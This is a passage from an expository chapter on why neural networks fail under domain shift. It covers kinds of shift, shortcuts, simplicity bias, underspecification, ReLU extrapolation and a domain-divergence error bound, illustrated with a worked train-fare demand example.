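# Neural networks on shifted data: why they fail and whether added constraints help

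## Domains, shifts and the two ways a model can fail

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which training sets so that the outputs fit known examples. Such networks often predict well on new cases from the same source as those examples, but much worse on cases from another source. For example, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network on chest radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States and then ran it on radiographs from Stanford Hospital. Among NIH patients kept out of training, the network flagged 42.4% of the radiographs labeled with edema (fluid in the lungs). At Stanford it flagged one of 121 (0.8%). For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), the share fell from 40.9% to 13.6%.

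The network could still tell sick from healthy patients fairly well. The usual measure of that ability is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Averaged over eight findings, it fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. The problem was the threshold, the score above which the network reports a finding. The researchers had tuned it on NIH data, and nearly all the Stanford edema cases scored below it. At two hospitals in Hanoi, the average AUROC over ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because panels of radiologists had labelled those images, whereas the NIH labels came from text mining of written reports.

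Moving to a new hospital does not hurt every model on every measure. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a meta-analysis of models for intensive care, found an average AUROC loss of 0.037 at new hospitals across 82 studies, but individual results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. A hospital therefore can't reliably predict its own result from the average.

### What ordinary training guarantees

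Suppose a railway company wants a model that predicts whether a traveller will drive or take the train. It has records of trips with train fares between €2 and €20, but it wants to use the model on long routes with fares of €40 to €120. The inputs $x$ are the fare, the cost of driving, the two travel times and the traveller's income. The outcome $y$ is the traveller's choice. A loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong each prediction is.

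The company would like the function $f$ with the lowest expected loss over all trips of the kind it recorded. If $P$ is the probability distribution behind those trips, this quantity is the population risk, $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(f(x),y)]$. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has $P$, only a sample of $n$ trips. Ordinary training therefore minimises the average over the sample,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

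and this is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.

The step from past trips to future ones rests on an assumption: the recorded trips are independent draws from $P$, and the future trips come from $P$ too. Under it, averages over a sample settle towards the population risk. Take a finished model and test it on $m$ fresh trips, with a loss between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, puts the test average within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2m}$ of the population risk with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 trips and 95% confidence that is about 1.4 percentage points. (The average on the training trips themselves is no such guide, since training chose the weights to make it small. This is why practitioners hold examples back.)

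Every quantity in that argument refers to $P$, so the bound doesn't constrain the error under $Q$, the distribution of expensive trips. Two models could give identical predictions for every fare up to €20, while above €20 one predicts "car" for everybody and the other predicts "train". They would have the same training loss, the same population risk under $P$, and the same score on any test set of cheap trips, however large. On the expensive routes, their error rates must add up to 100%. More data on cheap trips cannot distinguish them. Which of the many equally good fits a network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes the learner prefer one function over another.

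### Domains and kinds of shift

A domain is a source of data, such as one hospital, one city or one range of fares, with its own joint distribution over inputs and outcomes. Its support is the set of inputs it can produce. Fares of €2 to €20 lie in the support of the company's training domain, and a fare of €80 lies outside it. Domain shift is any difference between the distribution a model is trained on and the one it is used on. A joint distribution factors as $P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$, where $P(x)$ is how often each input occurs and $P(y\mid x)$ is how outcomes depend on inputs, or as $P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$. The common kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

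Under covariate shift, the inputs change but $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. The long routes have higher fares, but a traveller facing a given fare, travel time and driving cost would choose just as before. How much harm the shift does depends on whether the support of $P$ covers the new inputs. If the new routes only had more €18 fares and fewer €5 ones, the company could weight each training trip by $Q(x)/P(x)$, its frequency in the new domain divided by its frequency in the old, and the weighted average loss would estimate the risk under $Q$. At €80, however, $P(x)$ is zero and the data contain no trips to weight, so reweighting the cheap trips cannot estimate the loss there.

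Concept shift is a change in $P(y\mid x)$. For example, employers might pay for most trips on the long routes. Two travellers with the same €20 fare, travel times and income could then behave differently depending on the route, because one traveller's employer is paying. If the company had recorded who pays, this would be covariate shift, because the share of employer-paid trips would change but behaviour given the payer would not. The type of shift therefore depends partly on which inputs were recorded.

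Label shift changes how common each outcome is, $P(y)$, but not the distribution of inputs within each outcome group, $P(x\mid y)$. The move from cheap to expensive trips is not pure label shift, because fares rise for both train passengers and drivers. Suppose instead that fares stay low, but the company interviewed many of its cheap-trip travellers on station platforms, so that 60% of its records are train trips when the true share is 30%. The train passengers and drivers in the records are still typical of their groups, but there are too many train passengers. The company can correct for this simply by multiplying the predicted odds of taking the train by $(0.3/0.7)/(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.29$, which lowers a predicted probability of 60% to 30%.

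Label shift alone cannot explain why the share of edema cases that the network flagged fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford. Edema was far more common there, appearing in 121 of 720 radiographs (about 17%), compared with 484 of 21,834 (about 2%) in the NIH test set. But under pure label shift the edema cases themselves would look the same as before, so the network would flag the same share of them. The fall requires either different-looking images of edema or different criteria for the label. One possible cause is the way technicians took the pictures. The beam passed through the patient from front to back in 38.4% of the NIH radiographs and in 83.7% of the Stanford radiographs with a recorded view.

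Real shifts usually combine several types, and they affect other models as well as neural networks. *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* (Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) took models trained on 430 children with suspected appendicitis in Regensburg and tested them on 301 children in Düsseldorf. The random forest, an average of many decision trees, fell from an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.85 for diagnosis and from 0.90 to 0.75 for severity. The inputs had shifted, since the Düsseldorf children were younger and had higher inflammation values. The outcomes had shifted too, with appendicitis in 57.2% of the Regensburg children and 76.2% of the Düsseldorf children. There are also signs of concept shift. Surgeons operated on 38.4% of the children in Regensburg, well below the share with appendicitis, and on 80.5% in Düsseldorf, slightly above it. That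 suggests the hospitals had different policies on when to operate, although the Düsseldorf sample also left out some children who had received antibiotics instead of surgery.

### New samples, new domains and data from the target

A model can be tested on new patients from the distribution it was trained on or from a different one. *Deep learning algorithm for detection of acute heart failure* describes a network that detects the condition from electrocardiograms. Its developers split the records of one Korean hospital so that no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. The network's AUROC was 0.997 on the test set and 0.842 on MIMIC-IV, a database of American hospital patients. The first figure is an in-domain result, measured on new samples from the training distribution, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. The second is an out-of-domain result, which no number of additional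 Korean patients would have revealed.

A developer's options for handling a new domain depend on what data are available from it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes domain generalisation as training on labelled data from several domains, with no data from the target domain. The railway company would be in this position if it had trip records from five cities and had to predict choices in a sixth it had never surveyed. It would have to assume that something stays the same across all six cities, estimate it from the five, and build it into the model. Methods differ in what they treat as constant, and the data cannot confirm that it is also constant in the sixth city.

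Domain adaptation is the easier set-up, in which some target data are available during training. In the version Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz contrast with their own set-up, the target data are inputs without outcomes. For example, the company knows the fares and travel times on the long routes but has not yet observed any choices there. Other authors also use the term when a few target cases are labelled.

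Adding target data to the training set helps less than one might hope. Marcinkevičs and colleagues retrained their models on data from all the Regensburg children and 80% of the Düsseldorf children, then tested them on the remaining 20%. The random forest's AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.87 for diagnosis, stayed at 0.75 for severity, and fell from 0.85 to 0.83 for the choice between surgery and conservative treatment. With only about 60 children in the final test, these differences could easily be due to chance, but none of the results came near the 0.96 reached at the original hospital.

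### Wrong predictions and irregular responses

In all the failures so far, the model gives a wrong answer about a case. Another type of failure is visible only in how the answer changes as an input changes. Under the law of demand in economics, demand for a good falls as its price rises. Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep neural networks for choice analysis* that networks trained on travel surveys often break this law, predicting over some price range that more people will choose an option as it gets more expensive. They add that the problem often worsens out of domain. A change in output that contradicts well-founded knowledge is an irregular response.

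One failure can occur without the other. As an example with invented figures, we can suppose we know what share of a group of travellers on the long routes would take the train at each of three fares.

| Train fare | Actual share taking the train | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| €60 | 28% | 12% | 29% |
| €80 | 26% | 5% | 27% |

Model A responds in the right direction at every step, but its predictions are off by 13 percentage points on average. Model B is off by little more than one point, yet its predicted demand rises as the fare goes from €40 to €60. Model B is clearly better for planning how many carriages to run at today's fares, but its estimate of how many passengers a fare rise would push into cars has the wrong sign. A standard accuracy score would not reveal this error, because it compares each prediction with an outcome and never compares two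 predictions with each other.

They also differ in what it takes to detect them. An error needs an outcome to check against, which on a new route the company does not have. To find an irregular response one need only raise the fare in the input, leave everything else alone, and see which way the output moves. (Behavioural regularity, the share of cases in which it moves the expected way, is a measure of this kind.)

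The test is unreliable if the knowledge behind it is wrong. Feng and colleagues note long-running research on individuals who reverse their preferences or choose inconsistently, and they treat the law of demand as a claim about groups of travellers that allows individual exceptions. If some passengers took a high fare as a sign of a better train, a model that showed their demand rising with price would be right, and correcting it would introduce an error.

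### Soft and hard constraints

ERM asks only for a low average loss, so anyone who wants a particular behaviour has to add the request. A soft constraint, or regulariser, adds it to the training objective. In the form that Feng and colleagues use, training minimises

$$L(W)+\lambda\sum_{n=1}^{N}R(x_n;W),$$

where $W$ stands for the weights, $L$ is the ordinary loss, and $R$ measures how badly the model misbehaves at example $n$. For the railway, $R$ could be the slope of the predicted train share with respect to the fare wherever that slope is positive, and zero elsewhere. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of misbehaviour. At $\lambda=0$ we are back at ERM, and as $\lambda$ grows, training gives up more fit to the data in exchange for fewer violations.

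The penalty discourages upward slopes but does not rule them out, since a slope will remain if it improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty term. The sum also runs over training examples, all of them cheap trips, so a model can have a penalty of zero and still slope upwards at €80. Since $R$ needs no outcomes, one could evaluate it at invented expensive trips as well, provided one knows in advance roughly which trips the model will be used on. The natural way to choose $\lambda$ is by performance on held-out data, but held-out cheap trips are a poor guide to the value that works best on expensive ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider any domain-generalisation method incomplete if it comes without a rule for making such choices.

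A hard constraint restricts the network itself, so that no setting of the weights can produce the unwanted behaviour. The simplest example comes from the multinomial logit, a standard model of choice that predates deep learning. It assigns each option a utility, usually linear in the option's attributes, and a higher utility means a higher probability of being chosen. Suppose the choice is between driving and taking the train, the train's utility is $a-b\cdot\text{fare}-c\cdot\text{time}$, and the fare does not affect the utility of driving. The slope of the train's probability $p$ with respect to the fare is then $-b\,p(1-p)$. If $b$ is positive, this slope is negative at every fare, including fares outside the training data. An ordinary logit does not force $b$ to be positive, but an analyst can check its sign and reject a model that gets it wrong. Such a check is impractical for a deep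 network with thousands of interacting weights. Feng and colleagues observe that a network with no hidden layers has the same linear utilities as a logit.

A network with hidden layers can still keep the guarantee. One design feeds in the fare with a minus sign, allows only non-negative weights on every path from that input to the train's utility, and uses activation functions (the non-linear steps between layers) that never decrease. A higher fare can then lower the value at each step or leave it unchanged, so it cannot raise the train's utility. The network is less flexible as a result, because it cannot represent demand that rises with the fare, even where the data show such a rise.

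A model that is guaranteed to predict the right direction of change can still get the size of the change wrong. Model A in the table is a two-option logit in which the train's utility exceeds the car's by $1-0.05\cdot\text{fare}$. It puts the train's share at 62% for a €10 fare and 50% for a €20 fare, which might fit the cheap trips very well, and its predicted demand keeps falling as the fare rises to €120 and beyond. But at €80 its predicted share is 21 percentage points too low, because the sign of $b$ determines whether demand rises or falls with the fare, not how fast.

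## Why a network that fits its data can misbehave elsewhere

Since many functions fit the railway company's records equally well, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. In a neural network, that bias comes from many sources, including the architecture, the activation functions, the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights), the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Developers mostly choose these for fast training and good in-domain scores, and their influence on predictions in another domain is a side effect.

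### Shortcuts

The bias matters even when every part of a new input is familiar. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes so that location no longer predicted the answer, its accuracy fell to chance.

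At least three rules solve the original task: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three pass any test on images with the old arrangement. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it passes such in-domain tests but fails out of domain, where the intended rule would still work. People expect the network to use shape, but nothing in the images marks shape as the intended rule. The architecture can exclude some of the alternatives. This network was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have learned the location rule.

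Shortcuts in real data are harder to spot. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that worked well on chest X-rays from the hospitals in its training set but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The detector had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, it could predict pneumonia fairly well from the hospital alone. ERM does not discourage the use of such a clue, because the clue lowers the loss within the training distribution.

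### The pull of simple features

The star network may have learned location rather than shape, though either would have worked, because networks trained in the usual way favour whichever predictive feature is simplest. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested this on artificial data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly but one was much simpler than the rest. To see which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples and measured the AUROC again. Shuffling the simple feature lowered the AUROC to 0.5, which is equivalent to random guessing, while shuffling all the complex features left it at 1.0. This held even with 249 complex features.

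They found the same with images. Each example joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, a 0 always with a car and a 1 always with a truck. The trained networks' predictions depended only on the digit, and larger networks, regularisation and averaging over several networks did not change this. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to this task and reports that a trained network does respond to the photograph when the analysis keeps only the network's highest-ranked components. A network can therefore learn a feature without using it in its predictions, and it may be possible to recover that feature later.

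*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) shows how a simple feature crowds out a complex one in a case small enough to analyse. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $y=-x_1x_2$, so it is $+1$ when the first two numbers differ and $-1$ when they agree. The third number, $x_3$, equals the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the examples and has the opposite sign in the rest. The remaining numbers are noise. A two-layer network learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on a fresh batch of examples.

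Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone carries information about the label, so the network gains nothing from them until it combines the two. The third number, $x_3$, helps by itself from the start, and its weight grows exponentially fast. Soon the network classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin. These examples contribute almost nothing to further updates, so learning slows while the network has only weakly learned the true rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as $d$ grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the examples where $x_3$ agrees with the label and to 0 on those where it doesn't. This happens with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule if $x_3$ were absent.

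LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof needs $\lambda$ to shrink faster than $1/\log d$, so exceptions to the shortcut almost vanish from the data. If exceptions remain a constant share, their preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule in a separate group of neurons, without forgetting the shortcut. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that the same slowdown can be useful. Once the network has fully exploited a shortcut, the ordinary examples stop driving the weight updates, and the exceptions account for more of the updates that remain. In capable models, this can be enough to overcome the bias. The two results are compatible because LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem concerns data with almost no exceptions.

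This makes it sound as if more data should help, and up to a point it does. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A candidate rule $p$ has the total cost

$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to write the rule down, $N$ is the number of examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. With few examples the first term dominates and simple rules win. With many, accuracy wins.

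More data from the same sources can first remove a crude shortcut and later favor a more sophisticated one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the task is to tell water birds from land birds. A rule that looks only at the background takes 100 bits to write down and needs 0.2 extra bits per label. A rule that looks at the bird takes 1,100 bits and needs 0.1 extra bits per label. A third rule looks at the bird and also works out which photographer's collection the picture came from, because some photographers took mostly water birds. It takes 6,100 bits and needs 0.05 extra bits per label. Counting both the rule and the extra bits for the labels, the background rule takes the fewest total bits up to 10,000 examples, the bird rule from there to 100,000, and the photographer rule beyond that. But the photographer rule makes the same mistake as the pneumonia detector, and it may fail on pictures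 from new photographers.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits to which they had added a colour (a simple unreliable clue) and a watermark (a complex one). The features that the networks relied on changed with the amount of training data as the theory predicted. In such a benchmark, the experimenters set how complex and how predictive each clue is. A hospital doesn't know this for its own scans, so it cannot tell whether training on more scans would make its model more or less robust.

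The optimiser also affects how a network behaves on shifted data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that makes a network learn different features at a more even pace. The task was again to recognise digits, now with an added pixel that predicted the label only in the training data. When the pixel was faint, SGD gave the more robust network because it is biased towards the dominant feature, which was the digit. When the pixel was bright, it became the dominant feature, and Muon did better. Whether a weaker simplicity bias helps therefore depends on whether the simple feature is reliable, which can't be determined from the training data.

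### Equal scores, different models

Even with the data, architecture and optimiser fixed, training can produce different models because it uses random numbers. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same in-domain score. Such a procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

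Their simplest illustration is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ a person is infectious. Early in an outbreak, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so the early data determine only this difference. For example, $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early case counts equally well. But in the model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at 30% with the first pair and under 5% with the second. The pair a fitting program returns depends on where it starts its search.

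D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a neural network commonly used to classify images, on the photograph collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also trained 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, all starting from the same model already trained on a much bigger image collection. They then gave both groups several stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular weakness. Most of these tests used ImageNet photographs corrupted by software, while ObjectNet contains new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

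| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet copies' accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images was also little help in finding the copies that do better on corrupted images, because the correlation between the two was too weak to distinguish from zero. Even copies with similar average accuracy can disagree on individual images. Two ResNet copies gave different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of the ordinary images from the same categories.

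The table also shows that underspecification does not explain most of the loss. Pixelation lowers the average ResNet's score by 56 percentage points, while the standard deviation between copies is 2.4, so even a very lucky seed would leave the network far below its ordinary score. Most of the loss is common to all the copies, so it must come from what they share: their data, architecture and training method. BiT, which differs in data and size, loses much less. Its copies still vary, which suggests that scale reduces the average loss but does not remove the underspecification.

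In other applications, the seed affected how much a model used a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured how strongly each version linked pronouns to occupations by gender, even when the grammar settled the answer. The correlation between these links and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. In another test, ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease behaved alike on images from familiar cameras but varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training. That test used only 287 images from the new camera, so it is weaker evidence than the BERT result.

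In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between random seeds to the usual statistical comparison of two models. Claiming that one method beats the other then takes more evidence, because a single trained copy of each might differ by chance alone.

The copy of a network that does best on a stress test may not do as well on other data, so training many copies and keeping the best one is not a reliable remedy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares copies trained from different random seeds by their certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a mathematical proof shows that no small disturbance can change the answer. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the copies that did well on one test set also did well on another. For networks trained on images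 of frost on Mars, the correlation between scores on the two test sets was as low as 31.1%, so many of the best copies had done well by chance on one set of images.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a second kind of failure, in which learning the wrong rule improves a model's in-domain score. They cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the image, so a network had to use them to get the best possible in-domain score. When a task is only underspecified, a good model is already among those with top in-domain scores, and a constraint can select it without lowering accuracy. In the skin cancer case, a constraint that makes the network ignore the ink will lower the in-domain score, so a developer who judges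 models by that score will reject the better one.

### Straight lines beyond the data

The new inputs so far have mostly been rearrangements of familiar material. If the recorded fares stop at €20, the data provide no direct evidence about the right answer for an €80 fare, so the prediction depends on the form of the network.

The most common activation function is the ReLU, which outputs $\max(0,z)$, so it turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network with a linear output is piecewise linear, which means its graph is made of flat pieces joined at kinks. With one input, these pieces are straight line segments. Because there are finitely many pieces, the output along any fixed direction is linear beyond some last kink, which could be near or far away.

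Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that it becomes irrelevant fairly soon. Take any direction $v$ and move outwards from the origin along the ray $tv$. For every $h>0$ and every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, the slope of the network's output satisfies

$$\left|\frac{f((t+h)v)-f(tv)}{h}-\beta_v\right|<\varepsilon$$

once $t$ reaches a distance of order $1/\varepsilon$. To halve the remaining deviation from a straight line one therefore has to go about twice as far out. The limiting slope $\beta_v$ depends on the direction and on the training data. The theorem doesn't say that this slope is correct, or even that it has the right sign.

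The assumptions are narrow. The network has two layers and trains on squared error in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, meaning that it is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a certain scale, and learns in infinitely small steps. Training is then equivalent to kernel regression, a simpler method for which exact results are available. Real networks meet none of these conditions exactly. But when Xu and colleagues trained ordinary networks with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes, and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range, $R^2$ was always above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect line). The result also concerns distant points. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that extrapolation in the same regime is quadratic near the origin if the training data lie elsewhere.

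Xu and colleagues also proved that, under the same assumptions, a network recovers the true function everywhere if that function is linear, given enough data and a training distribution that covers every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some inputs never varied or were always positive, as raw fares and travel times are. They connect this to spurious correlations: if camels appear only in deserts, the data lack the direction "camel without desert", so the network has to extrapolate when shown a camel in a meadow. On this view, the beach cow and the €80 fare are both extrapolation problems.

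*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) starts from what a network can represent, however it was trained. Fitting the data puts kinks in a ReLU network's output where the target function bends. Beyond the last data point, the data don't require another kink, so the outermost linear piece continues without limit. A ReLU network trained on $y=x^2$ between $-3$ and $3$ ends with a slope of about 6 and continues as roughly $6x-9$. At $x=6$ that gives 27 instead of 36, and the error keeps growing as $x$ increases.

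Rocha and colleagues name two conditions for a network to extrapolate successfully. The network must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the data must cover all of the function's bends. A ReLU network trained on $|x|$ over a short interval around zero continues it almost perfectly. It could also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the data cover only three of them, it will not reproduce the other forty-seven. They conclude that ReLU networks fail to extrapolate any function that isn't made of straight pieces. This is right if the extrapolation must be exact at any distance from the data. Over a short distance, a straight line can be close enough to a gentle curve to be useful, though how close depends on the curve.

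Networks with other activation functions behave differently outside the training data. Sigmoid and tanh units level off at both ends, so networks built from them eventually become constant. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) argues that they already approach a constant near the border of the training data. But in measurements by Rocha and colleagues, a sigmoid network that had learned values up to 9 kept rising to about 20 on one side and 23 on the other before it flattened. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, the output grew without bound in both directions. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, tried several periodic activations and found that they consistently failed to continue periodic data, even when the network could adjust the period during training.

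A classifier has one more step, the softmax, which turns the linearly changing class scores into probabilities. If the scores keep growing at different rates, the largest soon far exceeds the others. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that as almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger number, the probability of some class tends to 1. The network therefore becomes almost certain about inputs far from anything it was trained on. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in the outermost linear piece, which is almost always true.

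### When networks fall back on a constant

Experiments with images often show the opposite. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred photographs, sketches, and reviews by new customers. The more easily a simple classifier could tell the new inputs from the training inputs, the closer the predictions came to a single constant, which was close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For classification, that guess is the frequency of each class in the training data, and for regression with squared error, it is the average outcome.

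Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the network's internal signals. Each layer's weights respond strongly to the few directions that mattered for the training data. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well with those directions, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then comes mostly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the trained networks, these added up to something close to the best constant guess. The researchers support this explanation with measurements and with a proof for a simplified class of deep ReLU networks.

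The drift toward a constant output can be useful. Kang and colleagues gave a network 1 point for naming the right one of ten classes, −4 points for naming a wrong one, and 0 points for abstaining. A blind guess scores $0.1\cdot 1-0.9\cdot 4=-3.5$ points on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. A network trained to predict the points for each action abstained more often as the images got noisier. A standard classifier never abstained, because the constant it drifts toward is a list of class frequencies, which doesn't include abstaining.

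Rocha and colleagues expect the two patterns to occur in different networks. They expect runaway lines from networks that predict an unbounded number from a few inputs without normalisation, and constants where the inputs have many dimensions, where normalisation layers hold the signals to a fixed scale, or where a softmax bounds the output. This is a useful first guide, except for the softmax. A softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, but the softmax classifiers in Hein and colleagues' theorem approach certainty, not the class frequencies. Normalisation isn't necessary for the drift towards a constant, since Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in networks with and without it.

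The size of the internal signal separates the cases better. Multiplying an input by a large number enlarges the signal in every layer. But pixel values have a fixed range, so Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly to images. A corrupted image usually differs from the training images in pattern rather than scale. The exceptions that Kang and colleagues report fit this explanation. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced larger signals than ordinary ones, and the predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened in a network that estimates age from photographs of faces when the researchers added speckled noise to the photographs. The network predicted higher ages, perhaps because the speckles resembled wrinkles.

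Developers have some control over the outcome. A layer norm rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread, which removes most of the effect of a very large input. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single layer norm anywhere in an infinitely wide network trained to convergence keeps the expected output bounded for every input. Without one, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. They also trained small real networks to predict a structural property of proteins, using proteins with a small surface area for training and proteins with a larger one for testing. In-domain, the networks had nearly the same $R^2$, about 0.60 with layer norm and 0.58 without, but on the larger proteins it was 0.50 with layer norm and 0.31 without. They point out that a bounded prediction can still be wrong,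 and that flattening a trend is a mistake where the trend continues.

### A train fare that raises predicted demand

The railway's problem has few inputs and no upper limit on the fare, so runaway lines are the main danger. Suppose a small ReLU network gives the train the utility

$$V(x)=-x+1.5\max(0,\,x-3.5)$$

at a fare of $x$ pounds, and the rival option, driving, always has a utility of 0. The predicted train share is then $1/(1+e^{-V(x)})$. The company has observed fares only up to £4. Up to £3.50 the slope of $V$ is $-1$, so demand falls as the fare rises. At £3.50 the second term switches on and the slope becomes $-1+1.5=+0.5$. For comparison, the last column gives the predictions of a model without the kink, whose utility is simply $-x$.

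| Fare | $V(x)$ | Share with the kink | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2.00 | −2.00 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| £3.50 | −3.50 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| £4.00 | −3.25 | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| £6.00 | −2.25 | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| £10.00 | −0.25 | 43.8% | under 0.1% |
| £20.00 | 4.75 | 99.1% | under 0.1% |

The network predicts that raising the fare from £3.50 to £10 would increase the train's share from about 3% to about 44%. It predicts that most travellers would take the train at fares above £10.50, and nearly all of them at £20, as we would expect from Hein and colleagues' theorem.

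The data could hardly have prevented this. If the company has 1,000 trips spread evenly over fares from zero to £4, about 125 have fares above £3.50. For those trips, the model without the kink predicts about three train passengers and the network predicts about four. One extra passenger, perhaps with a free ticket or a broken car, is enough to make the kink look like the better fit. The network's error is at most two percentage points inside the observed range, but the same piece of the function continues outside it, where there are no data to constrain it.

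A drift to the constant would not have helped the company either. The average train share over the observed fares is about 17%, and a network that predicted this average at £10 would also predict more passengers at £10 than at £4. Only a rule about the direction of the response would exclude both errors, and [a later section on training a network to respond in the expected direction] applies such a rule to this network.

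## Measuring the distance between two domains

Several measures quantify how much new data differ from the training data. A theorem relates the best known of these to the model's error in the new domain.

### A bound on the error in the new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers with two possible outputs, such as "car" and "train". Let $\epsilon_P(h)$ be the error rate of a classifier $h$ in the training domain and $\epsilon_Q(h)$ its error rate in the target domain, where the developer wants to use it. For every $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers (all networks of a certain size, for example) they proved that

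$$\epsilon_Q(h)\;\le\;\epsilon_P(h)+\tfrac12\,d(P,Q)+\lambda .$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary in-domain error. The second is half of a divergence between the two input distributions,

$$d(P,Q)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim P}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Big| .$$

The divergence compares how often two classifiers from the class disagree in each domain. If they disagree on 10% of the old inputs and 40% of the new ones, the gap is 0.3. The divergence is twice the largest gap any pair produces, so it lies between 0 and 2. It depends only on inputs, not on outcomes.

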